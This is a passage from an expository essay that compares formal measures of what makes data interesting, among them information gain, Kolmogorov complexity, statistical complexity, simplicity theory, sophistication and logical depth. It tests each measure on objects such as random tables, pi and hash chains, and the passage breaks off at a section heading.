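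For the random table, the observer considers all 2^1,000,000 possible tables equally likely. Her uncertainty about a cell before she reads it is again 1 bit, but this time knowing the table would remove all of it, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The cells are independent, so each one yields a full bit and the whole table yields a million bits.

| Observations | Gain from the coin (bits) | Gain from the table (bits) |
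|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | 1 |
| First thousand | 4.4 | 1,000 |
| First million | 9.4 | 1,000,000 |

No million-bit object can have a higher expected gain than the table, because the gain cannot exceed the entropy of what the observer sees. The table is therefore a superstimulus for information gain, just as static is for surprise. An observer that seeks information gain is not attracted to noise, but it is still attracted to arbitrary, permanent facts.

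Noise can still produce information gain if the observer does not know whether she is looking at noise or a permanent record. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a million bits are a permanent record and a 50% chance that they are fresh tosses of a fair coin. One look cannot tell her which, because both hypotheses gave the string the same probability. But it rules out every possible record except one, so the divergence of her new beliefs from her old ones is half a million bits, even if the object is the noise source. On a second look the string is different, and she realises that the facts she collected were worthless. That source then yields no more information gain, but each new noise source could fool her once until she learns to recognise them.

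### Truths that are not worth knowing

Philosophers have discussed examples similar to the random table. William Alston objected that if inquiry aimed only at true beliefs, memorising phone books would be worth one's time, which he considered absurd. Forty-three thousand random seven-digit numbers contain about a million bits, so a phone book of that size is much like our table. Alvin Goldman's example is the 323rd number in the directory of Wichita, Kansas, and Thomas Hurka's is the number of redheads in Beiseker, Alberta.

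Grimm (2011), in *What Is Interesting?*, asks why some truths, such as the numbers in a phone book, seem uninteresting. Alston and Goldman both restrict the aim of inquiry to truths about topics that interest us or matter to us. Grimm replies that this does not exclude the phone book, since anyone who wants to call the 323rd subscriber has an interest in the number. He adds that being curious about a question does not show that it is interesting. People will stop what they are doing to remember who sang a certain song, but he doubts that anyone would call the question interesting.

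In his own account, three questions lie behind much of our interest in the world: what there is, how it works, and how it got to be that way. He reads the first as asking what *kinds* of things there are. An elementary particle is a kind of thing, but a random patch of the Sahara is not, so the number of grains in it matters only to someone in the beach-sand business. He then argues that all three questions concern dependence, or how the parts of a system depend on one another. Newton's second law is interesting because it states how force, mass and acceleration vary together. Even the redheads become interesting if there are as many of them as blondes and brunettes combined, but then the interest is in the pattern.

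On this account, the problem with the table is that no cell depends on any other, so learning one leaves the rest as uncertain as before. By contrast, all million bits of the encrypted blank depend on its key. Yet for an observer who knows the cipher and that the message is blank, learning the key yields at most 128 bits of information. Information gain therefore ranks the table almost eight thousand times higher than the key, because it measures how many facts the observer learns and not how much else depends on each fact.

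Information gain adds up bits, so enough grains of sand will eventually score higher than any scientific law. A defender could say that every truth has a little interest of its own, and that we ignore the sand only because better topics are available. Grimm mentions philosophers who come close to this view, such as Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch. But to avoid ranking the sand above the law, the defender would have to say that small amounts of interest do not add up, and information gain would then no longer be the measure of interest.

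Dependence does not explain every case of interest either. Grimm admits that huge numbers of people are interested in the love lives of celebrities, and that a muffled conversation at the next table remains distracting even when nothing depends on it. He thinks an account of interest should accommodate such cases in some way. They mostly involve particular facts from which little else follows, and information gain is good at measuring facts of this kind.

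A more practical repair is to count only information that affects what the agent should do. *Exploration Potential* (2016) measures uncertainty about how much reward the best behaviour would bring, rather than uncertainty about the world. An agent learns to act optimally in the limit if and only if this quantity goes to zero. An agent guided by this measure ignores the random table unless some reward depends on its cells. But it also ignores dark matter unless some reward depends on it, and Grimm chose particle physics as an example because finding out seems important even if no practical benefit follows. The repair therefore works for an agent that already has a goal, but it does not define what is interesting in itself.

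### How the prior decides what is interesting

The total expected gain over a lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of the observer's prior, for the same reason that total surprise is limited. The mixture ξ contains ν with weight *w*(ν), so each divergence *D*(ν ‖ ξ) is at most −log₂ *w*(ν), and the average of these limits is the prior's entropy. But this limit also applies to noisy worlds. With infinitely many hypotheses, the entropy may be infinite. Leike points out that an agent with an unlimited horizon then needs another safeguard, such as giving less weight to distant gains.

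Expected information gain cannot exceed the observer's initial uncertainty, so an observer who considers a hundred hypotheses can expect at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from everything she will ever observe. Someone who is certain of everything gains nothing from even an excellent book. An observer with separate hypotheses about every grain of sand on a beach could gain information for decades by examining the grains, and this definition would count all of that work as interesting.

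The dispenser mazes of Aslanides and colleagues show this in practice. When only the dispenser's position is unknown, the KL-KSA has at most a hundred hypotheses, and it wanders at random once it has found the dispenser. With separate beliefs about every tile, it has much more to learn. In the illustrated run, it found the dispenser early, ignored the reward and went on to survey the maze. At step 440 it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because repeat visits kept sharpening its estimates, as with the coin. This model made the maze something like a random table. An agent with the same type of model for the whole world would have reason to catalogue individual atoms.

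The designer also chooses what the agent should gain information about. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of formal motives for curious agents, measures the information an agent gains about the parameters of its environment. It notes that the measure could also include the higher-level assumptions behind those parameters, which would give an agent with different interests.

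It is reasonable for the formula to use a prior, because interest depends on what people already know, and the entropy limit captures how interest fades as they learn. But the formula doesn't specify which prior to use. Two people who know equally much about a subject can differ in how finely they divide up what they don't know, and by this measure the one who divides it more finely will find the subject more interesting.

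### Observers with no hypothesis for noise

Information gain depends on the choice of hypotheses, even when that choice makes no difference to any prediction. Suppose Ann and Ben watch a stream of random bits that nobody can replay. Ann believes a fair coin produces each bit. Ben believes someone wrote the whole stream down beforehand, and he considers all possible streams equally likely. They give the same probability to everything that could happen, so they are equally surprised by every bit. Yet Ann's information gain is always zero, while Ben gains 1 bit each time, because in his view he is learning a fact about the world.

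An observer whose hypotheses are all deterministic is in Ben's position. She can't attribute an event to chance, so she treats every coin toss as a clue. If she has finitely many hypotheses, random tosses soon refute them all, after about twenty tosses for a million hypotheses. If she considers every computable sequence, some hypothesis always survives, and she keeps gaining roughly a bit per toss. Her information gain is then the same as her surprise, so the television attracts her as much as it would if she were seeking surprise.

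Milder versions of this mistake are common. A gardener who believes that her thermometer is exact will take every fluctuation in the reading for a change in the weather, and she will register a lot of information gain even when the temperature is constant. The solution is to include hypotheses with enough noise, as Orseau et al. did. But an observer who attributes too much to noise will miss real structure, and the formula doesn't specify how much of an unexplained pattern to attribute to chance.

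### A test of cheaper substitutes

Information gain is hard to compute in practice because the agent needs an explicit set of hypotheses and has to update all of them. Elmoznino and colleagues treat it as the ideal reward for a curious agent and ask whether a reward that needs less computation can come close. They use in-context learning, the ability of a large sequence model to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. They first train a model to predict the results of random actions in many environments, then freeze it. A second model, the policy, learns to choose actions using a reward computed from the frozen model's predictions.

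They compare three such rewards.

- **Surprise** is the frozen model's prediction error on the new observation.
- **Description length** measures how much better the model would have predicted the observation if it had already learned from it. This is a form of learning progress.
- **The sum reward**, which is new, measures how much the observation improves the predictions of everything later in the episode. To calculate it, they hide the observation from the model and see how much worse the later predictions become.

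The study also shows mathematically that in general environments, where each state depends on the one before, no reward built from finitely many of the model's predictions equals information gain on average in all cases. Two environments can match on everything such a reward measures and still differ in information gain, much as Ann and Ben do. The sum reward is biased here because it counts seeing the kitchen as a gain when this helps predict the next view, even for someone who knows the house by heart and learns nothing new about it.

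The result is better if each outcome depends only on the chosen action and the hidden facts, as in a series of separate experiments. Then information gain is at least the expected sum reward and at most the expected description-length reward, and both differences shrink to zero in the long run.

All the experiments use this easier setting. In the first, the policy chooses where to measure an unknown curved surface, and a checkerboard of tiles adds heavy noise to some measurements. The second is Mastermind, in which a player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs from feedback. The third is Alchemy, in which the player must work out how potions transform stones. Mastermind and Alchemy also have noisy versions, in which one peg colour or stone type, different in every episode, produces random results.

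Without noise, the policy trained on surprise did about as well at Mastermind as one trained directly on the task, and it also did well at Alchemy. With noise, it did worse than choosing at random in all three environments. On the surface task, its reward rose during training while its knowledge of the surface got worse. The other two rewards still worked well with noise, and the better of the two depended on the environment.

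This is good evidence that the substitutes avoid noise, at least on small problems with a known range of possible worlds. Elmoznino and colleagues list several obstacles to going further. A predictor trained on random actions may fail on the unusual data that a curious policy collects, and its input has a limited length. The rewards are also available only after an episode ends, which does not suit an agent that learns continuously.

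The study does not test whether information gain is the right ideal. All three environments contain a noise trap, but none contains a trap made of arbitrary facts. On a random table, the sum reward would behave slightly better than the ideal, because if the agent reads each cell only once, no cell helps to predict anything later and the reward is zero. But the agent can still earn a full bit per cell by reading every cell twice.

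### The test objects under information gain

The scores depend so much on the prior that this section scores the seven objects for three observers with different priors. All three know which objects stay the same from one look to the next. The first remembers every symbol and is the same observer who scored the objects for surprise. The second also finds every short rule, however long the computation takes. The third learns only the proportion of ones and treats everything else as noise.

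| Object | Remembers every symbol | Also finds every short rule | Learns only the proportion of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank tape | about 20 | about 20 | about 18 |
| Noise source | about 9 | about 9 | about 9 |
| Random table | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 9 |
| Digits of pi | about 1,000,000 | a few thousand at most | about 9 |
| Encrypted blank | about 1,000,000 | a few thousand at most | about 9 |
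| Hash chain | about 1,000,000 | a few thousand at most | about 9 |
| Book | 250,000 to 400,000 | at most 400,000 | about 9 |

*Information gain on the first look, in bits.*

For the first observer, every object except the noise source scores the same as it did for surprise, because a symbol that never changes is a fact the observer can learn. The book moves up from sixth to fifth. On a second look, the permanent objects yield nothing and the noise source yields half a bit.

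The second observer is an ideal that no computer can match, and her ranking is much closer to human taste, with the book second only to the random table. The third observer ranks the table low, but she also treats the plot of the book as noise and learns most from the blank tape. She can estimate a proportion near zero from a million zeros much more precisely than she can estimate one near a half from a million mixed bits. To value the plot but not the table, an observer would need a way to tell which details belong to an object's structure and which are incidental. With information gain, the prior determines that division.

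## Kolmogorov complexity and formulas that mix order with disorder

Surprise and information gain both depend on what the observer expects, so an observer with an unsuitable prior can find almost anything interesting. One way to avoid choosing a prior is to score the object itself. The obvious candidate is K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, because an object that needs a long description seems to have a lot in it.

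By this score, the random table and a recording of the noise source tie for first, at about 1,000,000 bits each. The book has at most 250,000 to 400,000 bits, and the digits of pi, the encrypted blank and the hash chain have no more than a few thousand each. The blank tape comes last, with perhaps 100.

K(x) therefore ranks the book above four of the six dull objects, but the top of the ranking is still wrong. Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, calls K(x) "quite useless as a measure of the complexity of natural systems", because nobody can calculate it and because independent random parts maximise it, whereas the parts of a complex system depend strongly on one another. Grimm's objection to counting grains of sand was similar. K(x) also doesn't depend on what a reader already knows, so a book scores the same on the hundredth reading as on the first.

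Rewarding simplicity instead reverses the ranking, so the blank tape is first and the book comes ahead of only the random table and the noise.

### Birkhoff's ratio

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed a formula for beauty that uses both order and complexity:

$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

For a polygon, the complexity *C* is the number of straight lines that contain its sides, and the order *O* is a total of points for symmetry, balance and similar features. A square has four lines and scores six points for order, so its aesthetic measure *M* is 6/4, or 1.5, the highest of the ninety polygons that Birkhoff scored.

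To apply the ratio to a string of *n* bits, we can use K(x) as its complexity and the number of bits saved by the shortest program, *n* − K(x), as its order:

$$M = \frac{n-K(x)}{K(x)} = \frac{n}{K(x)} - 1$$

Among strings of equal length, this ratio falls whenever K(x) rises, so it ranks them exactly as simplicity alone would. The blank tape scores about 10,000 and the book, at 300,000 bits, scores 2.3. Lower complexity increases the numerator and decreases the denominator, so the formula does not balance order against complexity, although it appears to.

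Birkhoff meant his measure for comparing objects of one kind. A square may well be more harmonious than an irregular star, but that doesn't make it more interesting. A machine that searched for the highest ratio of order to complexity would find the emptiest object of each kind.

### Order multiplied by disorder

A product can do what the ratio cannot, because it is zero if either factor is zero. López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, start from two systems that physicists regard as simple. A perfect crystal is completely ordered, and an isolated ideal gas is completely disordered. They wanted a measure that gives zero for both, and they proposed

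$$C = H\cdot D,\qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad D=\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac1N\Big)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of states the system can be in, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of state *i*. *H* is the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. *D*, the "disequilibrium", measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. A crystal is almost certainly in one particular state, so *H* is close to zero. A gas is equally likely to be in any of its states, so *D* is zero.

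A system with two states works like a coin, and the most complex coin by this measure lands on the same side about 89% of the time. Such a coin is hardly more interesting to watch than a fair one. In a later chapter of the same title, López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (2010) derive the probabilities that give larger systems the highest *C* for any given entropy. One state is more likely than the others, which are all equally likely.

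If there are very many states and the favoured one has probability *p*, then *H* is about 1 − *p* and *D* is about *p*². The score is therefore about *p*²(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 2/3. Feldman and Crutchfield cite this result in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* and give the maximum as 4/27. So the source of million-bit tapes that scores highest is a machine that produces the blank tape two times out of three and random bits the rest of the time.

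To score a single tape, we can cut it into bytes and use the frequency of each byte as its probability. A tape with half a million zeros followed by half a million coin flips scores 0.155. The highest score for any mixture of bytes is about 0.20, which requires about 70% of the bytes to be zero. An English book with the usual frequencies of letters and spaces scores only about 0.04. Much of its order lies in the sequence of its letters, which byte frequencies don't record.

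We could use longer blocks, but López-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the scale of observation. Their example is a computer chip, which looks like a tangle of components under a microscope and like a black box with a row of pins to the naked eye.

Feldman and Crutchfield show that this dependence is severe. Their formula for independent coins, with entropy in bits, gives a score of 0.60 to three coins that each land heads nine times in ten. Six such coins score 0.81, and a hundred score about one ten-millionth. Because the coins are independent, Feldman and Crutchfield think their complexity should be zero, or at least that six coins should be twice as complex as three.

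They then try to repair the measure by replacing *D* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal probabilities, which grows in proportion to the size of the system. For a long string with an entropy of *h* bits per symbol, the repaired score is proportional to

$$h(1-h)$$

This function is zero at both ends and reaches a maximum of 1/4 at *h* = 1/2. But it depends only on the entropy, so they reject their own fix.

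Others proposed such humps on purpose. Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, criticise a formula by Shiner, Davison and Landsberg:

$$\Gamma_{\alpha\beta}=\Delta^{\alpha}(1-\Delta)^{\beta}$$

Δ is the system's entropy divided by its maximum entropy, and the exponents α and β determine where the measure peaks. Crutchfield and colleagues call the measure "over-universal" because systems with the same disorder get the same score even if their structures differ.

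On the seven test objects, a hump does better than any formula so far. With K(x)/*n* as the disorder and both exponents set to 1, the book scores about 0.21 and no other object scores above about 0.003. The hump also matches the intuition that blank things and random things are both dull, and it fits experiments in which people prefer intermediate complexity.

The formula fails on an eighth object, the tape of half a million zeros followed by half a million coin flips. That tape's K(x) is about 500,000, so it gets the maximum score of 0.25, which is higher than the book's. Yet it is half a blank tape followed by half a random table, and the only other thing to learn about it is where the noise begins.

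Changing α and β moves the peak, but a mixture of coin flips and zeros can still reach it. With α = 1 and β = 2, the peak is at Δ = 1/3, and a tape with one third coin flips and two thirds zeros gets the maximum score. If a book compresses to a fraction *r* of its length, a tape with that fraction of coin flips and the rest zeros compresses equally well, so no function of compressibility alone can rank the book above the tape.

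Feldman and Crutchfield prefer excess entropy, which measures how much information one half of a sequence gives about the other. The tape that is half zeros and half coin flips correctly scores about zero. But half a million coin flips followed by an exact copy of them would score half a million bits, the most that the two halves of a million-bit tape can share. Excess entropy has a clear meaning as the memory stored in a sequence, which is what Feldman and Crutchfield want it for, but that memory can consist entirely of arbitrary detail.

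### Simpler than expected

The formulas so far compare an object's complexity with a fixed standard, such as its length. Dessalles (2008), in *SimplicityTheory*, compares it with the complexity that the observer expected. His unexpectedness is

$$U = C_w - C$$

The generation complexity, *C*w, is the number of bits needed to specify everything that had to happen to produce the event, according to the observer's model of the world. If a friend meets you by chance after passing through five four-way junctions, with three ways to go at each, *C*w is 5 × log₂ 3, or 7.9 bits. The description complexity, *C*, is the length of the shortest description the observer could use to identify the event.

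A lottery draw of 1-2-3-4-5-6 is exactly as probable as any other, yet people find it sensational, as Dessalles points out in I'MTech's *Simplicity theory*. Saillenfest, Dessalles and Auber (2016), in *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour*, put the generation complexity of every draw at about 20 bits. Most draws also take about 20 bits to describe, so their unexpectedness is about zero. The run from 1 to 6 takes at most 3 bits to describe, so its unexpectedness is at least 17 bits.

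Dessalles converts unexpectedness, *U*, into a subjective probability, 2^−*U*. A child in a car who sees 66666 on the odometer can describe the number by giving one digit and saying that it repeats, whereas generating it took five digits. If we don't count the word "repeat", the difference is four digits, so the child should feel that she has seen a one-in-ten-thousand event, which explains why she tells the driver.

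Suppose the million-bit blank tape comes from a source that the observer believes is random. Generating it took a million bits and describing it takes almost none, so its unexpectedness is nearly a million bits, which is close to the maximum for a tape of this length.

If a supposedly fair coin landed tails a million times in a row, people would find it interesting the first time, as one of the strangest events ever recorded. They would examine the coin rather than read the list of results, because the run is interesting as a sign that something is wrong with the coin.

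This suspicion also lowers the score. If the observer thinks that one machine in a million is jammed, then "the machine is jammed" explains the blank tape in about 20 bits, and the unexpectedness cannot exceed that. The score reaches the full million bits only if the observer is certain that the source is random.

By the hundredth blank tape, people would have lost interest. Dessalles lists habituation among the theory's predictions, and he answers the objection that simple situations are boring by saying that they are common, so picking out any one instance takes extra information. For example, it is easy to describe a window but not to specify a particular one. But picking out the hundredth blank tape takes only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which makes almost no difference to a score of a million. The loss of interest therefore has to come from a change in the observer's beliefs. Someone who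 has concluded that the machine is jammed expects the next blank tape, but someone who still insists that it is random should be amazed every time.

Saillenfest and colleagues built a small drawing program that shows the same problem. Each of 25 agents controls one pixel of a five-by-five grid and can make it black or white. The agents work toward patterns from a fixed list, preferring those that are unexpected and easy to reach from the current picture. A pattern's generation complexity is about 6 bits for every pixel that differs from a reference picture. Its description takes 1 bit if the grid is all one colour, 4 for a diagonal, 5 for a triangle and 7 for a line. If the reference picture is random, all these patterns are about equally far from it, so the most attractive are the ones with the shortest descriptions, all white and all black.

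Two extra rules stop the agents from settling there. Once they reach a pattern, it becomes the new reference picture and is no longer unexpected. They also ignore patterns more than seven pixels away. With these rules, the program went through almost all the patterns on its list. When the agents could consider more distant patterns, they mostly aimed for a plain grid. So most of the variety seems to come from the added rules, and the formula alone favors a blank picture.

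If the observer is certain that the source is random, *C*w is always a million bits, so the formulas in this table depend only on K(x). The table assumes that K(x) is 100 bits for the blank tape, 2,000 for each of the three objects with short rules and 300,000 for the book.

| Object | K(x) | Birkhoff's ratio | Hump | Unexpectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank tape | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 999,900 |
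| Noise source, random table | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pi, encrypted blank, hash chain | 2,000 | 499 | 0.002 | 998,000 |
| Book | 300,000 | 2.3 | 0.21 | 700,000 |
| Half zeros, half coin flips | 500,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 500,000 |

The book's score of 700,000 bits assumes that it was typed at random. Its generation complexity is much lower if an author wrote it, so Simplicity Theory is better suited to the events in a story, or in the news, than to the text as a string. Dessalles also adds a separate term for emotional intensity, which lets the theory treat some subjects as more important than others. None of the other formulas in the table has such a term.

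### Cream in coffee

Another approach is to remove the random detail first and measure the complexity of what remains. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) begins with a cup of coffee into which someone has just poured cream. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream sits on top of the coffee, and again once the two have mixed. In between, there are swirls and tendrils. Entropy rises throughout, so it cannot be what makes the middle stage look interesting.

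"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" defines the apparent complexity of a picture *x* as *H*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is a function that smooths the picture and *H* is a measure of entropy, which can be Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. The paper models a cup of coffee as a square grid whose top half starts as cream and bottom half as coffee. In the "interacting" version, each step swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cells, one of cream and one of coffee. In the "non-interacting" version, every cream particle takes a random step at once, and several particles can share a cell.

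To smooth the picture, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it and sorted the averages into three shades: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They then used gzip to compress both pictures, and estimated complexity from the compressed size of the smoothed picture and entropy from that of the original.

In both versions, entropy increased while complexity rose and then fell. The peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid. Other compression programs gave similar curves. (Shalizi thinks that using gzip to measure complexity is simply confused. The digits of pi show why it can mislead, although here the pictures were at least compared with others of the same type.)

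But part of this result came from the smoothing. Where the average lay near the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations made cells switch from one to the other, and gzip needed extra bits to record the switches. Aaronson and colleagues therefore tried seven shades and set any cell within one shade of its row's most common value to that value. This removed most of the hump in the non-interacting version but left the hump in the interacting version.

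They also proved that the smoothed picture has a short description when the particles don't interact. Such particles wander independently, so the expected amount of cream in a region depends only on its height and the time. In large enough squares, the actual amount stays close to this expectation. After *t* steps on a grid of width *n*, describing the smoothed picture therefore takes only about log₂ *n* + log₂ *t* bits, plus a constant. For a grid of width 100 after a million steps, that is about 27 bits plus the constant.

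The only evidence for the hump in the interacting version came from simulations, and there is reason to doubt that hump too. Swapping two cells of cream would change nothing, so the rule is the same as swapping random neighbours, apart from its pace. The expected amount of cream again depends only on height and time. Probabilists call this model the symmetric exclusion process and have shown that its cells are never positively correlated. This keeps the fluctuations in large squares small, so the same argument seems to apply. The tendrils in a real cup come from currents in the liquid, which neither version includes.

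The more general objection is that the result depends on the choice of *f*. Aaronson and colleagues raise this objection by asking whether a blur based on human eyesight would measure a property of the coffee or of our eyes. They reply that some choices are physically natural. Particles affect their neighbours, and instruments detect large features more easily than small ones, so it makes sense to average over nearby cells. Dehghani (2025) argues in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* that any measure that separates structure from randomness has to begin with such a choice.

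This answer works well for coffee but not for a book. Suppose we smooth the test objects by replacing each block of a thousand bits with one of three shades, according to its share of ones. The noise, the random table and the three objects with short rules all become an even grey, and the blank tape stays blank, so all six correctly get low scores. But the book also becomes an even grey. Its plot depends on the exact letters, and smoothing makes pages from different novels look much alike.

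The highest-scoring tape has one of the three shades at random in each block. Its apparent complexity is 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits, though the tape is just a random table with larger cells. To keep the plot of the book and remove this pattern, a smoothing function would have to distinguish meaningful from arbitrary detail at every scale. Aaronson and colleagues would like the measure itself to make that distinction, which sophistication is meant to do.

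## Sophistication and logical depth

Smoothing a picture requires someone to decide beforehand which details are incidental. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed avoiding that decision by splitting the shortest description of an object into one part for its structure and another for its random detail, and measuring only the first part.

### Two-part descriptions

The first part is a model, which here means a finite set *S* of strings that includes *x*. Its length, K(*S*), is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of *S* and then halts. The second part is the position of *x* in that list, which takes log₂|*S*| bits to specify.

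The tape that scored higher than the book on the hump consists of half a million zeros followed by half a million coin flips. A good model for it is the set of all million-bit strings that start with half a million zeros. A program of perhaps 100 bits can list this set, and the index that picks out the tape takes 500,000 bits, one for each flip. The set of all million-bit strings is just as simple, but its index takes a million bits. A set that contains only this tape needs no index, but its program has to include all the flips, so the noise would count as structure.

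Sophistication is the length of the simplest model that keeps the whole description nearly as short as possible:

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x)=\min_S\big\{K(S)\;:\;x\in S,\;\;K(S)+\log_2|S|\le K(x)+c\big\}$$

Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, replace sets with functions that halt on every input. They also review several other variants, most of which agree up to small changes in the score and in *c*.

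The slack *c* is necessary because splitting a description usually adds a few bits. Suppose the shortest program for the random table is 50 bits shorter than the best split description with a simple model. With no slack, only models about as complicated as the table would qualify, and a million coin tosses would score about a million bits. If the slack were a million bits, the set of all strings would qualify as a model for everything. We use a slack of 1,000 bits from here on. The blank tape, the random table and the half-and-half tape then all score about 100 bits, as we would intuitively expect.

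The program must also halt. Otherwise, a short program could run all other programs in parallel and keep listing every string it found with a complexity of at most K(x). Aaronson and colleagues point out that this set would serve as a model for any *x*, so no string would be sophisticated.

### Strings that no simple model fits

Some strings have very high sophistication. Kolmogorov called them absolutely non-stochastic. A diagonal argument, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list, proves that they exist.

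1. Take all programs of at most 498,000 bits that list a set of million-bit strings and halt. Keep the sets with at most 2^501,900 members.
2. There are fewer than 2^498,001 such programs, so their sets contain fewer than 2^999,901 strings altogether. That leaves most of the 2^1,000,000 strings of this length outside every set.
3. Let *x* be the first string, in numerical order, that lies outside them all.

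Any model of at most 498,000 bits that includes *x* must have more than 2^501,900 members, so its index alone takes more than 501,900 bits. But *x* has a program of less than 499,000 bits. The program stores the number of programs of at most 498,000 bits that eventually halt. It runs them all side by side until that many have halted, which means the rest never will. Then it lists the sets and outputs the first string they all miss, which is *x*. Every model of up to 498,000 bits therefore gives a description at least 2,900 bits longer than this program, and the slack allows only 1,000, so the sophistication of *x* is more than 498,000 bits. Other constructions, which Aaronson and colleagues cite, reach almost the full length of the string.

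If a larger set compressed *x*, we could cut it into pieces small enough for the list, and one of them would contain *x*. So no model under 498,000 bits can shorten *x* by more than a few hundred bits. People would find *x* as dull as the random table, because they could not tell the two apart.

However, *x* does have value in principle. Antunes and colleagues note that strings of nearly maximal sophistication encode which smaller programs halt. Many open problems in mathematics can be stated as questions about whether a short program ever halts, so a reader who could decode *x* could solve many of them. But decoding it would take about as long as running the slowest of those halting programs, which is far longer than any forecast of the universe's lifetime.

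Nobody can exhibit a highly sophisticated string. If a short program printed it, its complexity would be low, and so would its sophistication. Chaitin's theorem also rules out a proof that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, so a machine that searched for the most sophisticated string could never recognise it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) says this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

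Sophistication is also sensitive to the choice of slack. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, raising the slack from *c* to *c* plus a multiple of log *c* lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. One remedy is coarse sophistication, the smallest value of *c* + soph_*c*(*x*) over all *c*. For a string of *n* bits, it cannot be much more than *n*/2. If K(*x*) is below *n*/2, the set containing only *x* keeps the sum within this limit. If K(*x*) is above *n*/2, a slack of about *n* − K(*x*) is enough to allow the set of all *n*-bit strings, which has a short description. The string *x* that we constructed comes close to the limit, so it is a superstimulus for coarse sophistication as well.

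### Why the book scores no higher than the blank tape

Strings that people can produce have the opposite problem. Consider the set of all million-bit strings that some program of at most 2,000 bits prints within 10^30 steps. We can list this set by running every such program for 10^30 steps, so a few hundred bits describe it. The digits of pi belong to the set, and the program that prints them serves as the index that picks them out, which takes about 2,000 bits. The set's description and the index together are within the slack, so pi has a sophistication of at most a few hundred bits. The encrypted blank and the hash chain belong to the same set, so the same bound applies to them.

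The trick also works for long programs. If the shortest description of the book is 300,000 bits long and unpacks within 10^30 steps, we can raise the limit on program length to 300,000 bits. The book's grammar, characters and plot all go into the index, and the model contains little more than the length and time limits. Raising the time limit to 10^1000 steps would hardly lengthen the model, so it makes little difference if unpacking the book takes much longer than we think.

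Half-mixed coffee involves chance, but Aaronson and colleagues show that its sophistication is low too. Their model is the set of all cups that the mixing program produces with about the same probability as the given cup. This set has a short description, consisting of the mixing program, the grid size, the number of steps and the approximate probability. (Listing the set for a half-cream grid of 100 by 100 cells means calculating probabilities for about 2^9,993 arrangements, but K(*S*) ignores running time.) A typical cup is a random member of its set, whether or not it has tendrils. The argument covers every short program that uses random numbers, and Aaronson and colleagues conclude that sophistication is irrelevant to physical systems like the coffee cup. If the laws of physics amount to such a program, most of the contents of our libraries also have low sophistication.

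### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988 to measure running time instead. In its simpler form, the logical depth of *x* is the running time of the fastest program among those of nearly the shortest length:

$$\mathrm{depth}_c(x)=\min\big\{\mathrm{time}(p)\;:\;p\text{ prints }x,\;\;|p|\le K(x)+c\big\}$$

Logical depth is meant to measure how much work went into making an object, with the shortest program that prints the object taken as the most plausible account of where it came from. The blank tape is shallow because a short loop prints it in about a million steps. The random table is also shallow, because a program that contains the whole table is almost as short as any other that prints it, and only has to copy it out.

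Without slack, a single unusual program could determine the depth. Some program for the random table might be one bit shorter than the copying program but take a billion years to run, and the table's depth would then be a billion years. The slack also corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. If we choose a program's bits by tossing a coin, each extra bit halves the chance of getting that program, so with a slack of 1,000 bits, a slow program sets the depth only if it is more than 2^1000 times as probable as every faster one.

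Logical depth can still jump suddenly when slack is allowed. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) describes a sequence of strings for which one more bit of slack, at the right point, changes the depth from incomputable to computable.

The hash chain doesn't have this problem. A program of about 2,000 bits produces it by evaluating SHA-256 four trillion times in sequence. A longer program could skip some of these evaluations by storing outputs. Each stored output takes 256 bits and saves a billion evaluations, so a slack of 1,000 bits saves three billion, or less than 0.1% of the total. If no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved, the chain's depth is about four trillion evaluations.

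That makes it a superstimulus. Someone who studies the chain for a year will find no pattern except the rule, which was public from the start. Nobody needs the chain, except perhaps to prove that the computation took place. This weakens the possible defence that depth correctly measures the four and a half days of computing the chain would save someone who needed it. A chain with ten times as many steps between outputs scores ten times as high but is no more interesting.

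| Object | Sophistication (bits) | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tape, random table, half-and-half tape | about 100 | about a million steps |
| Digits of pi | a few hundred at most | under a minute of computing |
| Encrypted blank | a few hundred at most | under a second |
| Hash chain | a few hundred at most | four and a half days |
| Book | probably a few hundred at most | unknown |
| Non-stochastic string | over 498,000 | longer than any feasible computation |

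The encrypted blank is shallow because its shortest program contains the key. Trying every key would take trillions of years, but depth counts only the time needed to produce the object from its short description, not the time needed to find that description.

The book's position depends on the length of its shortest description, which nobody knows. If a compressed file of about 300,000 bits is close to the shortest, the book unpacks in under a second and is shallower than pi, but if a much shorter description simulates the author and her world, the book is far deeper than the hash chain. Another reservation, from Aaronson and colleagues, is that richly patterned objects need not take long to make. Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule for switching the cells of a grid on and off, quickly produces patterns that many people would regard as complex.

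### One measure on two scales

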